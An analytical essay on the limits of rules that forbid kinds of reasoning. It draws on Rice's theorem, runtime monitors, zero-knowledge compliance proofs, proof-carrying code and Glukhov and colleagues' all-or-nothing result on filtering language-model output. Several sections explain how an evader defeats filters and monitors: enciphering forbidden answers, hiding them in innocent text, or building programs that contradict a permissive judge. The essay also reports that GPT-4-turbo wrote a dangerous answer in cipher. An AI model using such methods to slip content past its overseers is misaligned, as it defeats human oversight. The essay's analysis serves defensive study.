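# Splitting Forbidden Reasoning into Permitted Pieces: The Limits of Narrow Rules on Thought

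## What a rule against a kind of thought must decide

A thought predicate is a formal test that a computation passes or fails depending on what it reasons about. An example would be "This process did not work out how to build such a weapon", if someone could state it precisely enough to check. "Thought predicate" is a working label, not an established term. The ideas behind it come from computability theory, cryptography, computer security and philosophy, where they mostly have other names.

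The judge is whatever applies the predicate, whether a filter, a monitor or the verifier of a proof. An evader is a reasoner who tries to reach the forbidden result while every piece the judge examines passes. A broad rule leaves the evader little room, but it also stops a lot of legitimate thinking, so the people who write it always have a reason to narrow it. The question for everything that follows is what a determined evader can still reach if they do.

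### Computations, traces and tests

A computation is a run of a procedure on an input, and its trace is the ordered record of its steps. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), treats a run as a finite or infinite sequence whose entries may be atomic actions, larger operations, or successive states of the program. The choice of entries matters a good deal for reasoning. A list of the sentences in an argument and a list of the arithmetic operations in a processor may record the same line of thought, but a test that makes sense for the sentences may be unworkable for the arithmetic.

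A predicate is a function that returns true or false. A judge can apply one to a program, to decide what the program would do, or to a trace, to decide what it did. Schneider's paper concerns monitors that watch the steps of a run and halt it when it is about to break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about future steps or other runs that might have happened. Compilers and theorem provers fall outside this class by definition, because they analyse a program's text to deduce facts about all its possible runs.

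### Overbreadth and underbreadth

A rule is too broad where it forbids legitimate reasoning (false positives) and too narrow where it permits reasoning it was meant to forbid (false negatives). In a made-up example, a judge faces 1,000 computations, 10 of which are of the forbidden kind.

| Rule | Forbidden, stopped | Forbidden, passed (underbreadth) | Legitimate, stopped (overbreadth) | Legitimate, passed |
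|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 6 | 1 | 989 |
| Broad | 10 | 0 | 198 | 792 |

The narrow rule makes 7 errors and the broad one 198. Of the 208 computations that the broad rule stops, fewer than one in twenty is actually forbidden, simply because forbidden computations are rare to begin with. On a plain count of mistakes the narrow rule wins easily. (A rule that stopped nothing at all would make only 10 errors, which suggests that a plain count is the wrong measure.)

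The count also assumes that the rule does not affect which computations occur, but an evader will choose ones it does not cover. If the ten forbidden computations are ten routes to one result, the narrow rule blocks four and the evader takes one of the other six, so the rule only makes the result somewhat less convenient to reach. If they lead to ten different results, the narrow rule prevents four of them. How much a given amount of underbreadth weakens the rule therefore depends on how many routes lead to the same result, which the table cannot show.

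Security engineers often deliberately accept rules that are broader than necessary. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one, but also forbids harmless runs. The strictest possible policy forbids every run.

That drawback is hard to defend when the rule applies to human beings. International human rights law protects freedom of thought absolutely, as McCarthy-Jones (2019) points out in *The Autonomous Mind*, although it has no settled definition of "thought". He argues that the protection should extend to diaries, notebooks and internet searches because these are arguably parts of thinking, not just traces of it. This is a proposal, and a court that adopted it would be going beyond existing law. His version of the right also covers not having to reveal one's thoughts, so a judge who reads a person's trace would breach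 it even when the verdict is "permitted". Whether programs have any comparable claim is a separate question, but people use programs to think with, and blocking a program burdens those people.

### A worked case: the nonperson predicate

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a thought predicate that errs in only one direction. He was worried about AI systems that try to predict people. The most accurate model of a person might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person itself, and a system that tests millions of hypotheses could create and delete huge numbers of such models. He wanted a test that the system could apply to a candidate model before running it.

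The test must return 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. Yudkowsky's 2015 wiki page *Nonperson predicate* therefore labels N(c) = 0 "Definitely not a person" and N(c) = 1 "Don't know". The test accepts unlimited overbreadth (returning 1 for harmless programs) in order to avoid any underbreadth (returning 0 for a person).

This lean makes the problem easier in one respect, because nobody has to define a person. It is enough to know some conditions under which a process surely is not one. The lean also weakens an objection that a reader made under the 2008 post, that personhood may come in degrees, because the grey cases can all go under "don't know".

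Several such tests can be combined so that a computation is cleared if any one of them returns 0. Each new test then enlarges the set of permitted programs, and the combination is sound if every test is sound. With monitors of Schneider's kind, by contrast, a run must satisfy all of them, so each additional monitor shrinks what is permitted. Yudkowsky's arrangement lets a designer reduce overbreadth gradually without increasing underbreadth, but a single unsound test makes the whole combination unsound.

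The test is useful only if it clears something of interest. Yudkowsky remarks that "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person" meets the definition. A test that clears only the empty computation meets it too. In *Mindcrime*, a related wiki page, Yudkowsky writes that a useful test must clear some designs for an AI, some designs for its internal parts, and some models of human beings good enough for the job at hand. These programs are complicated and close to what the test is meant to exclude.

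The page gives several reasons to expect trouble there. People disagree to an unusual degree about which programs are conscious. The judge also cannot clear programs by subject matter, since almost any rich enough subject can host arbitrary computation. Even a simulation of gravity, if the system were vast enough, could encode a computer that in turn encoded a person. And when a rule blocks the most effective way of modelling humans, the next most effective way is unusually likely to be a loophole that nobody thought of. This can happen without ill will, because ordinary pressure towards accurate prediction is enough to lead to the loophole. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no nontrivial nonperson predicate, and the later pages do not supply one. *Mindcrime* mentions avoiding the problem by building agents that never model minds in much detail. That replaces a fine-grained test with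 a broad restriction on subject matter, and limits the agent to tasks it can do without such models.

Unlike working out a weapon design, which hurts nobody until someone gets hold of the result, running a suffering simulation does harm within the computation itself, whatever the system outwardly does, so a judge who sees only outputs is no use. Another reader of the 2008 post argued that a ban on running a detailed simulation need not be a ban on considering the hypothesis, because the system might reason about it abstractly, although those methods would also have to pass the predicate. A rule on thought has to specify whether it forbids a conclusion or a way of reaching it.

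### Rules about meaning and rules about form

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of rule for filters on language models. The model's provider fixes a set of permissible strings, and the filter replaces any string outside the set with a permissible one, such as a refusal. A semantic rule defines the set by what strings mean, for example "gives no instructions for illegal activities", while a syntactic rule defines it by their form, for example "contains no slur from this list". A judge can apply a syntactic rule by looking for a pattern.

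The weapon test and the nonperson predicate are both semantic, meaning that they concern what a computation is about or what it amounts to. The same content can take endlessly many forms. A syntactic rule is far easier to apply, but it tests something other than what its writers care about. A list of forbidden words will stop historians and arms inspectors who have to use them, and it will pass a text that has the same meaning in different words. Glukhov and colleagues concede that very restrictive syntactic rules can close this gap by confining a model to pre-approved inputs or outputs. But such a model is not much use for anything new, which is a milder version of the problem with the rocks-only predicate.

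Computability theory rules out a procedure that judges the meaning of every program correctly, so designers who need a guaranteed answer tend to check a program's form instead. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), for example, puts a wrapper around an AI workflow and checks it wherever it acts on the outside world. The checks are "intentionally structural and total", meaning that they look at structure and return an answer on every input. They don't try to decide whether a program will halt or do its job correctly. In return, the design comes with a proof that the wrapper leaves the observable results of permitted runs unchanged. Tests of the specification that links the model to the running system found no disagreement on more than 70,000 random sequences of instructions. The result is solid, but it covers only actions, and a thought predicate would have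 to apply to what the program works out between them.

### The unit of judgment

The same words make different rules depending on what the judge applies them to. The possible units include:

- one step of a trace
- one output, such as a single answer from a language model
- the full trace of one run
- a program, taken as the set of all the traces it could produce
- one mind's whole history, across many runs
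- a group, whose histories the judge considers together.

A judge who rules on small units of reasoning can intervene early but must give some awkward verdicts. Schneider shows that a monitor that works by halting runs cannot let a later step redeem an earlier one. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of it must also count as breaking the rule, because the run might stop there. Such a monitor therefore cannot enforce the rule "reasoning about attacks is fine when a defence follows". When a security researcher works out an attack in order to block it, the monitor must either stop the researcher at the attack or let everyone past that point. A judge who waits for the complete trace can apply the rule as intended, but only after the reasoning has happened.

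A monitor that judges one step at a time can still take earlier steps into account. One of Schneider's examples is a two-state monitor that forbids sending a message after reading a file. Each action is allowed on its own, and the monitor needs only one bit of memory, recording whether a read has taken place, to forbid the combination.

Other rules cannot be checked by testing single traces, even complete ones. Whether information flows from a variable x to a variable y depends on the values that y takes in other possible runs, so a single run in which both equal 1 does not show whether one depends on the other. Computer scientists call a property of sets of traces a hyperproperty, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) develops formal languages for stating and checking such properties. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) places the boundary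 between one machine and several, since a program generates histories and a protocol that runs across a network generates sets of histories. A thought predicate can apply to either one trace or a set of them. "This run did not derive the design" can be tested on one trace, but "These four people could not put the design together from what each has worked out" is a claim about a set of histories, and it could be false even if all four people pass an individual test.

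### Proving compliance without showing the reasoning

A judge who has to read a trace to test it learns everything in it. Cryptography offers a two-stage way to avoid that.

The reasoner first publishes a commitment to the trace, which *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) compares to a document in a sealed envelope: nobody can see the contents, and the person who sealed it cannot change them. The reasoner then gives a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic argument that the contents have some stated property. In the paper's example, an agency commits to a decision policy, the facts of a case and the outcome, then proves that applying the policy to the facts gives that outcome, without revealing any of the three. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the standard requirements for such a proof. An honest prover can convince the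 verifier of a true statement (completeness), a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge).

A compliance proof for a thought predicate would show that the committed trace passes. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, have built something of roughly this shape for firms that let outsiders work on confidential data. Their system records the outsider's operations as a trace τ, publishes a hash C (a short fingerprint) of the trace, and proves the statement

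C = SHA256(τ) and CheckIFC(τ) = 1

while keeping τ private. CheckIFC is the predicate: it tests whether sensitive data left the protected area only through approved channels. In the four workloads for which they break the costs down, the proof took about nine seconds each time. The proof does not establish that τ is a true record of what happened. Secure hardware vouches for that. Bing and colleagues also state that the guarantee is narrower than full correctness of the program, that it depends on the data owner having written the right policy, and that it does not extend to covert channels such as the timing of operations.

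A log of operations on data is much simpler than the reasoning of a neural network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys existing proofs for AI, which certify that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, that a training run followed its declared steps, or that training had some property, such as a stated amount of added noise. None of them certifies what the model was reasoning about. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that proofs of the first kind have been demonstrated for small models, but puts the overhead for the largest models orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

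If both obstacles were overcome, the proof would show that the committed computation satisfies the stated predicate, but nothing about conditions the predicate omits. The encoding in Gabbay (2026), *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, makes this easy to see. It translates each condition into a polynomial expression that is never negative and equals zero exactly when the condition holds. "Both φ and ψ" becomes the sum of the two expressions, which is zero only if both are. A condition that nobody wrote down adds no term, so the sum can be zero even when that condition fails. Gabbay says that a certificate does not prove that the specification is the right one, and Kroll and colleagues make the same point about verified software, whose specification may be too vague, unlawful or bad policy.

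Gopalakrishna describes how someone could exploit this. His system lets one software agent prove to another that a customer's order is under a spending cap without revealing the amount. If agents could write their own predicates, a compromised agent could register an enormous cap and then truthfully prove that it had complied. He therefore has a governance team sign every predicate. This guards against bad faith, but a predicate written narrowly for good reasons will still let through whatever its wording leaves out, with a valid proof attached.

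The word "committed" also sets a limit. Gopalakrishna's system must refuse any protected action that arrives without a proof, because a proof can't constrain actions that can be taken without one. An order to a broker has to pass through some gate where the proof can be checked, but most reasoning doesn't. A proof about one run, or even a long history of runs, doesn't cover what the reasoner did on another machine or in a notebook.

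## Why no procedure can judge the meaning of every program

A compliance proof needs a predicate that some procedure can evaluate. If the predicate concerns what a program will do, Rice's theorem (1953) limits which procedures can exist. How much this limit matters for a predicate about thought depends on whether the procedure examines a program or a finished run, and on which mistakes it is allowed to make.

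### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such a procedure, Halt(P, I), which returned true if program P stops on input I and false if it doesn't. A program is text, so it can be the input to another program, or to itself. We could then write a program called Paradox, which takes a program P and runs Halt(P, P). If the result is true, Paradox goes into an endless loop, and if the result is false, it stops. If we run Paradox on its own text, it loops when Halt's result is that it stops, and stops when Halt's result is that it loops. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

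Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. He proved that no procedure can decide a nontrivial semantic property correctly for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, so two programs that always agree in their outputs either both have the property or both lack it. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

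To see why, suppose a judge could always tell whether a program outputs some forbidden text D on at least one input. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t that does the following, whatever its own input:

1. run a on i and throw away the result
2. output D.

If a stops on i, then t reaches step 2 and outputs D. If a runs forever, t never reaches step 2. The judge only reads t, so its verdict reveals whether a stops on i without anyone having to run t. A judge that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

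The same argument works for other properties. Step 2 becomes "do whatever b does", where b is some program that has the property. If a runs forever, t gives no output on any input, just like a program that only loops, so the judge must give both the same verdict. The argument requires that the looping program lack the property. If it has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property instead, since swapping a judge's answers turns it into a judge for the opposite property.

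Rice showed that the problem remains even for programs that always stop. Consider a program u that takes a number n, runs a on i for n steps, and outputs D if a has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program stops on every input, and it outputs D for some n exactly when a eventually stops. A judge who could tell whether u ever outputs D would therefore again have solved the halting problem. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many values of n to check.

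Rice stated that there is no effective general method for getting any information at all about a program's set of outputs from the program. He added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem concerns methods that work for all programs, and it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible for people to understand.

### Programs that a language model reads or writes

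The 2023 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues and its revised version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), apply Rice's theorem to filters on language models. Users ask these models to read and write code, and a provider may want to block code that would work as malware. Both versions define a program's meaning as its input-output behaviour and let the provider choose which behaviours to permit. By the theorem, no filter can then decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible.

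They then extend the result from programs to text in general. A simple procedure can tell whether a string is a program in some fixed language. If a filter could sort every string correctly, the two together would sort every program correctly, which is impossible. So a semantic rule that covers programs along with other text is undecidable as a whole.

That much is valid, but the 2024 version summarizes it as the claim that no algorithm can universally determine whether text is permissible, which is easy to read too broadly. The result implies undecidability only for programs, as Glukhov and colleagues say themselves. It may be hard to judge whether a paragraph of English explains how to commit tax fraud, but Rice's theorem is not the reason. A provider could also avoid the undecidability by blocking all code, but that would block harmless programs too.

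Rice's theorem as stated also doesn't cover a thought predicate like the weapon test, because the test depends on how a program reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Two programs might both print 42 on every input, with only one of them first working out a weapon design and discarding it. The test would distinguish them even though their outputs agree, so it is not semantic in Rice's sense. The proof can still be adapted. Let step 2 of t work out the design, and let a be a search for whole numbers that solve some polynomial equation, which involves no reasoning about weapons. No procedure can tell in general whether such a search will succeed, so none can tell in general whether t will reach the forbidden reasoning.

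### Judging a run after it has finished

A judge who waits until a run is over has an easier job than one who must read the program and predict what it will do. The trace of a finished run is finite, so any test that a procedure can carry out will give an answer. In the example above, no general method can determine whether u outputs D for some n, but anyone can find out what u does for n = 1,000 by running it.

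Language models are usually in this easier position. Glukhov and colleagues write that when a prompt contains programmatic instructions, "the outcome can only be determined by running the model". But providers do run the model, it stops after a limited amount of text, and they can hold the answer back until they have checked it. (Whether they can tell what the answer means if the user has asked for it in code is a separate problem.)

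Waiting for a run to finish before judging it doesn't help where the computation itself does the harm, as with a simulated person. It also doesn't help if the trace contains a program and the rule is about what that program will do later. To apply the rule "this run did not write any malware", the judge has to predict how the code in the trace will behave, so Rice's theorem applies again even though the run is finished. By contrast, a judge can always check whether the text D appears anywhere in a finished trace.

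### Machines with limits

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, because they have finite memory and inputs of limited length. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it works deterministically and receives no new input, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. A judge can therefore decide whether it stops by watching it for 2ⁿ steps.

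This method is impractical. Three hundred bits, enough to store about 37 characters, have roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking every input is also impractical, since there are more than 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters.

Those numbers show only that brute force is hopeless, but a version of the Paradox argument also limits how fast a cleverer judge could be. Suppose a judge could tell, for every program and in fewer than T/2 steps, whether the program stops within T steps. Paradox could then run the judge on itself and do the opposite of what the judge predicted. So a judge that is right about every program can't be much faster than running the program. A slower judge can still be right about every program, and Paradox can't contradict it because Paradox would use up its T steps before the judge answered.

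Glukhov and colleagues rely on experience here. A general method for verifying what programs do has proved difficult to build, and their main example is malware detection, since malware writers try to avoid detection. This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but not that undecidability is the cause, and a judge with better tools might do a lot better.

They also concede that the theorem guarantees only that some unverifiable cases exist, and that adversaries may not be able to find or exploit them reliably. The program t supports this. If t gets stuck in step 1, it gives the evader nothing. If it finishes step 1 in a reasonable time, a judge who runs it for that long will see what it does.

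### Judges that err on one side

Undecidability rules out a perfect procedure but still allows many imperfect ones. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland make this point about type systems, which check a program's text for certain errors before it runs. A type system that tries to exclude every run-time error cannot always terminate, be sound and be complete all at once. "Sound" means that it rejects every program with an error (no underbreadth), and "complete" means that it accepts every program without one (no overbreadth). A type system can have any two of these three properties if it gives up the other.

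Suppose the designer accepts a procedure that may never give an answer. For the rule "never outputs D", Rice's paper contains a procedure that detects every program that breaks it. The procedure runs the program on all inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and reports it as soon as D appears. If the program never outputs D, the procedure runs forever without a verdict. Rice also proved that no procedure can eventually confirm every program that never outputs D without also confirming some that do output it.

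A procedure that decides whether a program may run can't take forever, so designers normally require it to give an answer and accept that it will wrongly allow some programs or wrongly block others. It will make infinitely many of these errors, because if it were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a list of those exceptions would make it always right, which is impossible.

Whether the judge's error helps an evader depends on which kind of error it is. A program can contain a copy of the judge, run the copy on the program's own text and then contradict the verdict by outputting D if the verdict is "harmless" and nothing if it is "forbidden". If the judge never stops a harmless program, it can't return "forbidden" here, because that verdict would make the program harmless. It must return "harmless", and the program then outputs D. If the judge never passes a forbidden program,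 it must return "forbidden", and the program then does nothing. That verdict is also wrong, but an evader gains nothing from having a useless program stopped.

So at least one recipe can find a blind spot in a judge that leans towards permission, and it requires only the judge's code and enough time to run it. A designer could patch this case, but the patched judge is a new judge with a blind spot of its own. Keeping the code secret would help for a while, but Glukhov and colleagues recommend against relying on secrecy. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works.

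### Making the reasoner supply the proof

Since a judge can't work out for every program whether it is harmless, the usual solution is to make someone else do the work. Type systems shift a little of it to programmers, who have to write in a restricted form in which every value has a type, such as whole number or text. The checker rejects any program whose types don't fit together. If the type system is sound, the programs it accepts never produce the errors it covers. The online textbook OpenDSA states that a safe and decidable type system must sometimes reject programs that would behave well. The Maryland slides give the example of a loop followed by an attempt to write to a position outside an array. If the loop never ends, the bad write never happens, but the checker can't establish this without determining whether the loop ends.

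Proof-carrying code goes further by requiring each program to come with a formal proof that it obeys a published safety policy. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to packet filters, small programs that pick out which network messages an application receives. Such filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty one can do a lot of damage. In their design, the kernel publishes the policy and checks each filter's proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. It then runs the filter without further checks.

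In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the producer of the code marks it with invariants, which are statements that hold every time a run reaches a certain point, such as "this register contains a list". A fixed procedure turns the code and its invariants into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer has to prove the formula. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it receives, so the producer can't substitute an easier one, and then checks the proof mechanically. Finding the proof can be very hard, especially finding the invariants for loops, but checking it is quick. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the result is a different program that is also safe.

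This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because the consumer only checks whether a given text is a valid proof, which depends on the text's form. The consumer never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. If the policy and the checker are sound, a program that breaks the policy has no valid proof, however ingenious the evader, so underbreadth relative to the stated policy is zero.

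Requiring a certificate that a program never outputs D excludes some harmless programs, and some of this overbreadth is unavoidable. In any fixed proof system, a computer could list all valid proofs one after another, and so list every program that has such a certificate. By Rice's result, no procedure can list exactly the programs that never output D. Every certified program is one of these, so the list must omit some harmless programs, which have no certificate in that system.

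Other harmless programs do have certificates, but finding one is a lot of work. Here is a small example:

```
for s = 6, 7, 8, ...
    for all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3 with a + b + c + n = s
        if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ
            output D and stop
```

The program outputs D only if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. Andrew Wiles published a proof of the theorem in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, so we know the program never outputs anything. To certify the program without changing it, a producer would have to supply a proof of the theorem that a machine can check step by step. The program was just as harmless in 1990, but nobody could have supplied any proof of the theorem then.

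In practice, the producer would add a line that compares each output with D and blocks a match. The new program is easy to certify, and if the old one was harmless, it produces the same outputs, only slightly more slowly. Necula similarly suggests inserting a check before an array access, which makes it easy to prove that the access stays within bounds. So when a program can test for the forbidden output as it runs, requiring a proof is less restrictive than it first seems.

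This works because D is an exact text. The policy for packet filters was also precise, since it specified which parts of memory a filter could use. Nobody has a comparable formula for "works out how to build such a weapon". Even with precise policies, Necula thought direct verification was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and he put more hope in compilers that produce a proof as they translate the code.

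Undecidability rules out a narrow, exact rule that can judge any program in advance, always gives an answer, and permits all the harmless programs and no others. A broad rule can still require a proof or a restricted form and reject everything else, much as the nonperson predicate treats every unclear case as a possible person. But a rule that always gives an answer and never blocks a legitimate program will let infinitely many forbidden programs through.

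## Why encoded content defeats a judge who sees only the output

Rice's theorem covers only programs, and strictly only those running on machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that covers any text, even of limited length. Someone can write a forbidden message in code. A recipient who can decode it gets the same content as from the plain message, but a judge who doesn't know the code may be unable to tell it from harmless text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a judge who sees only outputs must forbid everything or permit everything.

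### The all-or-nothing theorem

The argument involves a language model, a user, and a judge who reads each output before the user does. A transformation is a rule that turns every string into some string and never turns two different strings into the same one, so anyone who knows the rule can undo it. The argument has three premises:

- If a message is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the recipient can turn back into the original. Glukhov and colleagues call this the invariance of semantic censorship.
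- The model can give its answer in transformed form when a user asks it to.
- The judge doesn't know which transformations the recipient can undo.

Suppose the model can output only 00, 01, 10 or 11, and only 11 is forbidden. One possible transformation swaps 00 and 11 and leaves 01 and 10 unchanged.

| Output the judge sees | The answer, if the model wrote plainly | The answer, if the model used the swap |
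|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 11 (forbidden) |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 (forbidden) | 00 |

The judge can't tell which column applies. The output 00 might be an encoded 11, so the judge has to forbid it. Other transformations swap 11 with 01 or with 10, so the judge has to forbid those outputs too, which leaves no permitted outputs. The only way to avoid this is to have no forbidden messages.

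The general proof works the same way. If a rule permits some strings and forbids others, some transformation swaps a permitted string with a forbidden one. The permitted string could therefore be an encoding of the forbidden one, so the rule should have forbidden it too, which is a contradiction. In the paper's words, "either nothing is permissible, or everything is". A filter that permits nothing can't even return a refusal.

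The theorem reads the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2024 version, but two of its premises changed in ways that matter below.

*What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski 1986), a lecture first given in 1966, contains a similar result from logic. Tarski asked which notions stay the same however we rearrange the things in the world, as long as no two things end up in the same place. Among classes of things, only the class of everything and the empty class do. A rule about outputs picks out a class of strings, so if it has to stay the same under every such rearrangement of the strings, it must pick out either all of them or none.

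Tarski also described how allowing fewer rearrangements preserves more distinctions. If we may only move a figure and enlarge or shrink it evenly, we can still tell a right-angled triangle from an equilateral one. If we may also stretch it more in one direction than another, all triangles become equivalent, but they still differ from quadrangles. If we may bend it like wire, a triangle is equivalent even to a circle.

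So a judge who can rule out some codes can keep part of the rule. If the only code anyone can use swaps 00 and 11, the judge can forbid those two strings and permit 01 and 10. This stops harmless uses of 00, but no forbidden message gets through. Or suppose every available code replaces each letter with another one throughout the text. Such a code can turn "noon" into "deed" but never into "moon", because the first and last letters have to stay equal. To stop "noon", the judge has to forbid every word with the same pattern of repeated letters, but can permit all others. The theorem reaches its extreme conclusion only because it lets the user apply any transformation.

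### Is a disguised message still forbidden?

According to the invariance premise, if describing how to commit tax fraud is forbidden, describing it in code to someone who can read the code should be forbidden too. The preprint presented this as an intuition. The 2024 version also appeals to a definition of information in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023), which takes it from a little-known 1953 article by Claude Shannon. Shannon's famous 1948 theory measures how much information a source contains, but unrelated sources can contain the same amount. Under the 1953 definition, two random variables carry the same information if each is a function of the other, so a reversible encoding leaves the information unchanged.

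A random variable, such as "the answer the model is about to give", might have taken other values, but a particular string has only one value. In the scheme that Delsol and colleagues describe, everything with only one possible value carries "null information" and belongs to the same class, so a particular weapon design and a particular weather forecast are equivalent. If we apply the definition to individual strings, the all-or-nothing conclusion follows immediately, but only because the definition doesn't distinguish between strings.

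A reversible transformation also doesn't necessarily preserve meaning. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) requires its transformations to be invertible, so that no information is lost, but tests by experiment whether the meaning survives. For example, a transformation that swaps one weapon design with one weather forecast is invertible, but most people would still read the forecast as being about the weather.

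To see when the premise is right, we need to ask how much of the message the recipient gets from the output and how much from elsewhere. The one-time pad makes this easy to work out. It is a cipher whose key is a random string of bits, as long as the message. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the message, and the recipient flips it back. If the message is 11, the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce the outputs 11, 10, 01 and 00. When all four keys are equally likely, so are all four outputs, and the same is true for every other message. The output therefore gives a judge who doesn't know the key no evidence about the message:

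P(message | output) = P(message)

If the judge thought there was a 1% chance that the message was 11, the chance is still 1% after the judge sees the output. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. The theory comes from Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and the textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* traces it to a memorandum that circulated among a few cleared researchers at Bell Labs in 1945. Perfect secrecy holds only if the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused.

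Suppose the user and the model chose the key before there was a message. The key alone therefore contains no information about the message, and neither does the output alone, as we have just seen. But together they determine the message. The user has received a forbidden answer, so the invariance premise gives the correct result here.

Suppose the model outputs 00 as a plain answer to a harmless question. Later, someone who already knows the forbidden message works out that the key 11 turns 00 into 11, and gives the user this key. The user can now decode the output into the forbidden message, but the model contributed nothing to it, since any other output would have worked with a different key. Similarly, for any weapon design as long as today's weather forecast, there is a key that turns the forecast into that design. But nobody can work out the key without already having the design, so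 everything the user learns about weapons comes from the key.

In both cases the output is 00, the key is 11 and the message is 11, so the finished texts don't show which case it was. The cases differ in whether a different message would have changed the output. Like information flow between variables, that depends on what would have happened in other runs.

The invariance premise, as worded, forbids the output in both cases, because in both the user knows a transformation that turns it into the forbidden message. This is too strict. A model that prints the same sentence whatever anyone asks gives users no information, but the theorem forbids that sentence too, since some transformation swaps it with a forbidden one. Elsewhere in the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues treat a single fixed output as the one thing a filter can safely permit. That seems right to me, but it doesn't fit with the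 theorem.

Whether an output is permissible therefore depends on who receives it and what they already have. The premise partly reflects this, since it applies only if the recipient knows how to undo the transformation. But the theorem requires a single set of permitted strings for all recipients. A rule about pairs of outputs and recipients avoids the contradiction. It permits 00 for someone who reads it plainly and forbids it for someone who agreed on the swap with the model. This rule is still hard to apply in practice, because the judge must know who has agreed on what.

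### What the model can do and what the judge can guess

The preprint by Glukhov and colleagues assumes that a model can transform its output and give the result instead. The 2024 version assumes only that the model can output the transformed answer, so the plain answer need never exist as text. Both versions let the user choose any transformation, but no real model could handle them all. Even four strings have 24 possible transformations. For strings of 100 letters, most transformations have no description shorter than a table with more than 10¹⁴¹ rows.

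An evader needs only one suitable transformation, but the swaps in the proof are a poor choice. To ask a model to swap a particular weather forecast with a particular weapon design, the user would have to supply the design. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know in advance what the model would output or which outputs are permitted, so an attacker would need a cipher that works on any answer.

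A general cipher usually turns English into gibberish. You can't see this in the example with four strings, because 00 looks just as ordinary as 11. With longer texts, only a tiny fraction of possible strings are readable, and a coded message is very unlikely to be one of them by chance. Even a one-time pad, which hides the content of a message perfectly, doesn't hide that there is a coded message.

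Glukhov and colleagues tested a simple classical cipher on the models of the time. GPT-4-turbo wrote a dangerous answer in the cipher, with a few mistakes. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo recognized the encoded answer as dangerous, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. With less familiar versions of the cipher, the models neither wrote meaningful encoded answers nor recognized dangerous ones. These models are old, and their encoding mistakes offer little protection. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model that can run code can leave the encoding to an ordinary program, which doesn't make such mistakes.

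The proof's step from "the user may know the code" to "the output is forbidden" is also valid only if the judge must never pass anything that might be forbidden. A judge who may make some mistakes can go by probabilities instead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 out of 10,000 outputs look like random characters, and that 20 of these are forbidden answers in code, while the other 80 are passwords, checksums and compressed files. If the judge blocks all 100, it stops every forbidden answer of this kind and blocks less than 1% of the harmless outputs. A judge like this is still possible under the theorem, which only rules out certainty.

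The evader might respond by making the coded message look ordinary. Shannon's paper lists "concealment systems", such as invisible ink or a message hidden in an innocent text, as a separate type of secrecy system. Blocking gibberish is useless against these systems, and the judge's success depends partly on its computing power.

### A judge who sees the encoding step

Glukhov and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't apply to a judge who sees the user's inputs as well as the model's outputs. If the user's instructions include the swap, a judge who reads them knows which column of the table applies, so 00 is no longer ambiguous. Even if the user describes the transformation as a complicated program, the judge can watch the model run it on the answer in question.

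Seeing the inputs doesn't help the judge if the user and the model share a key that the judge can't work out from those inputs. Glukhov and colleagues discuss how this could happen. The judge then has to look for the answer before it is encoded. If the model passes a plain answer to a separate program for encoding, the provider can check it first. If the model encodes the answer as it writes, there may be no plain text to check, leaving only the model's internal state.

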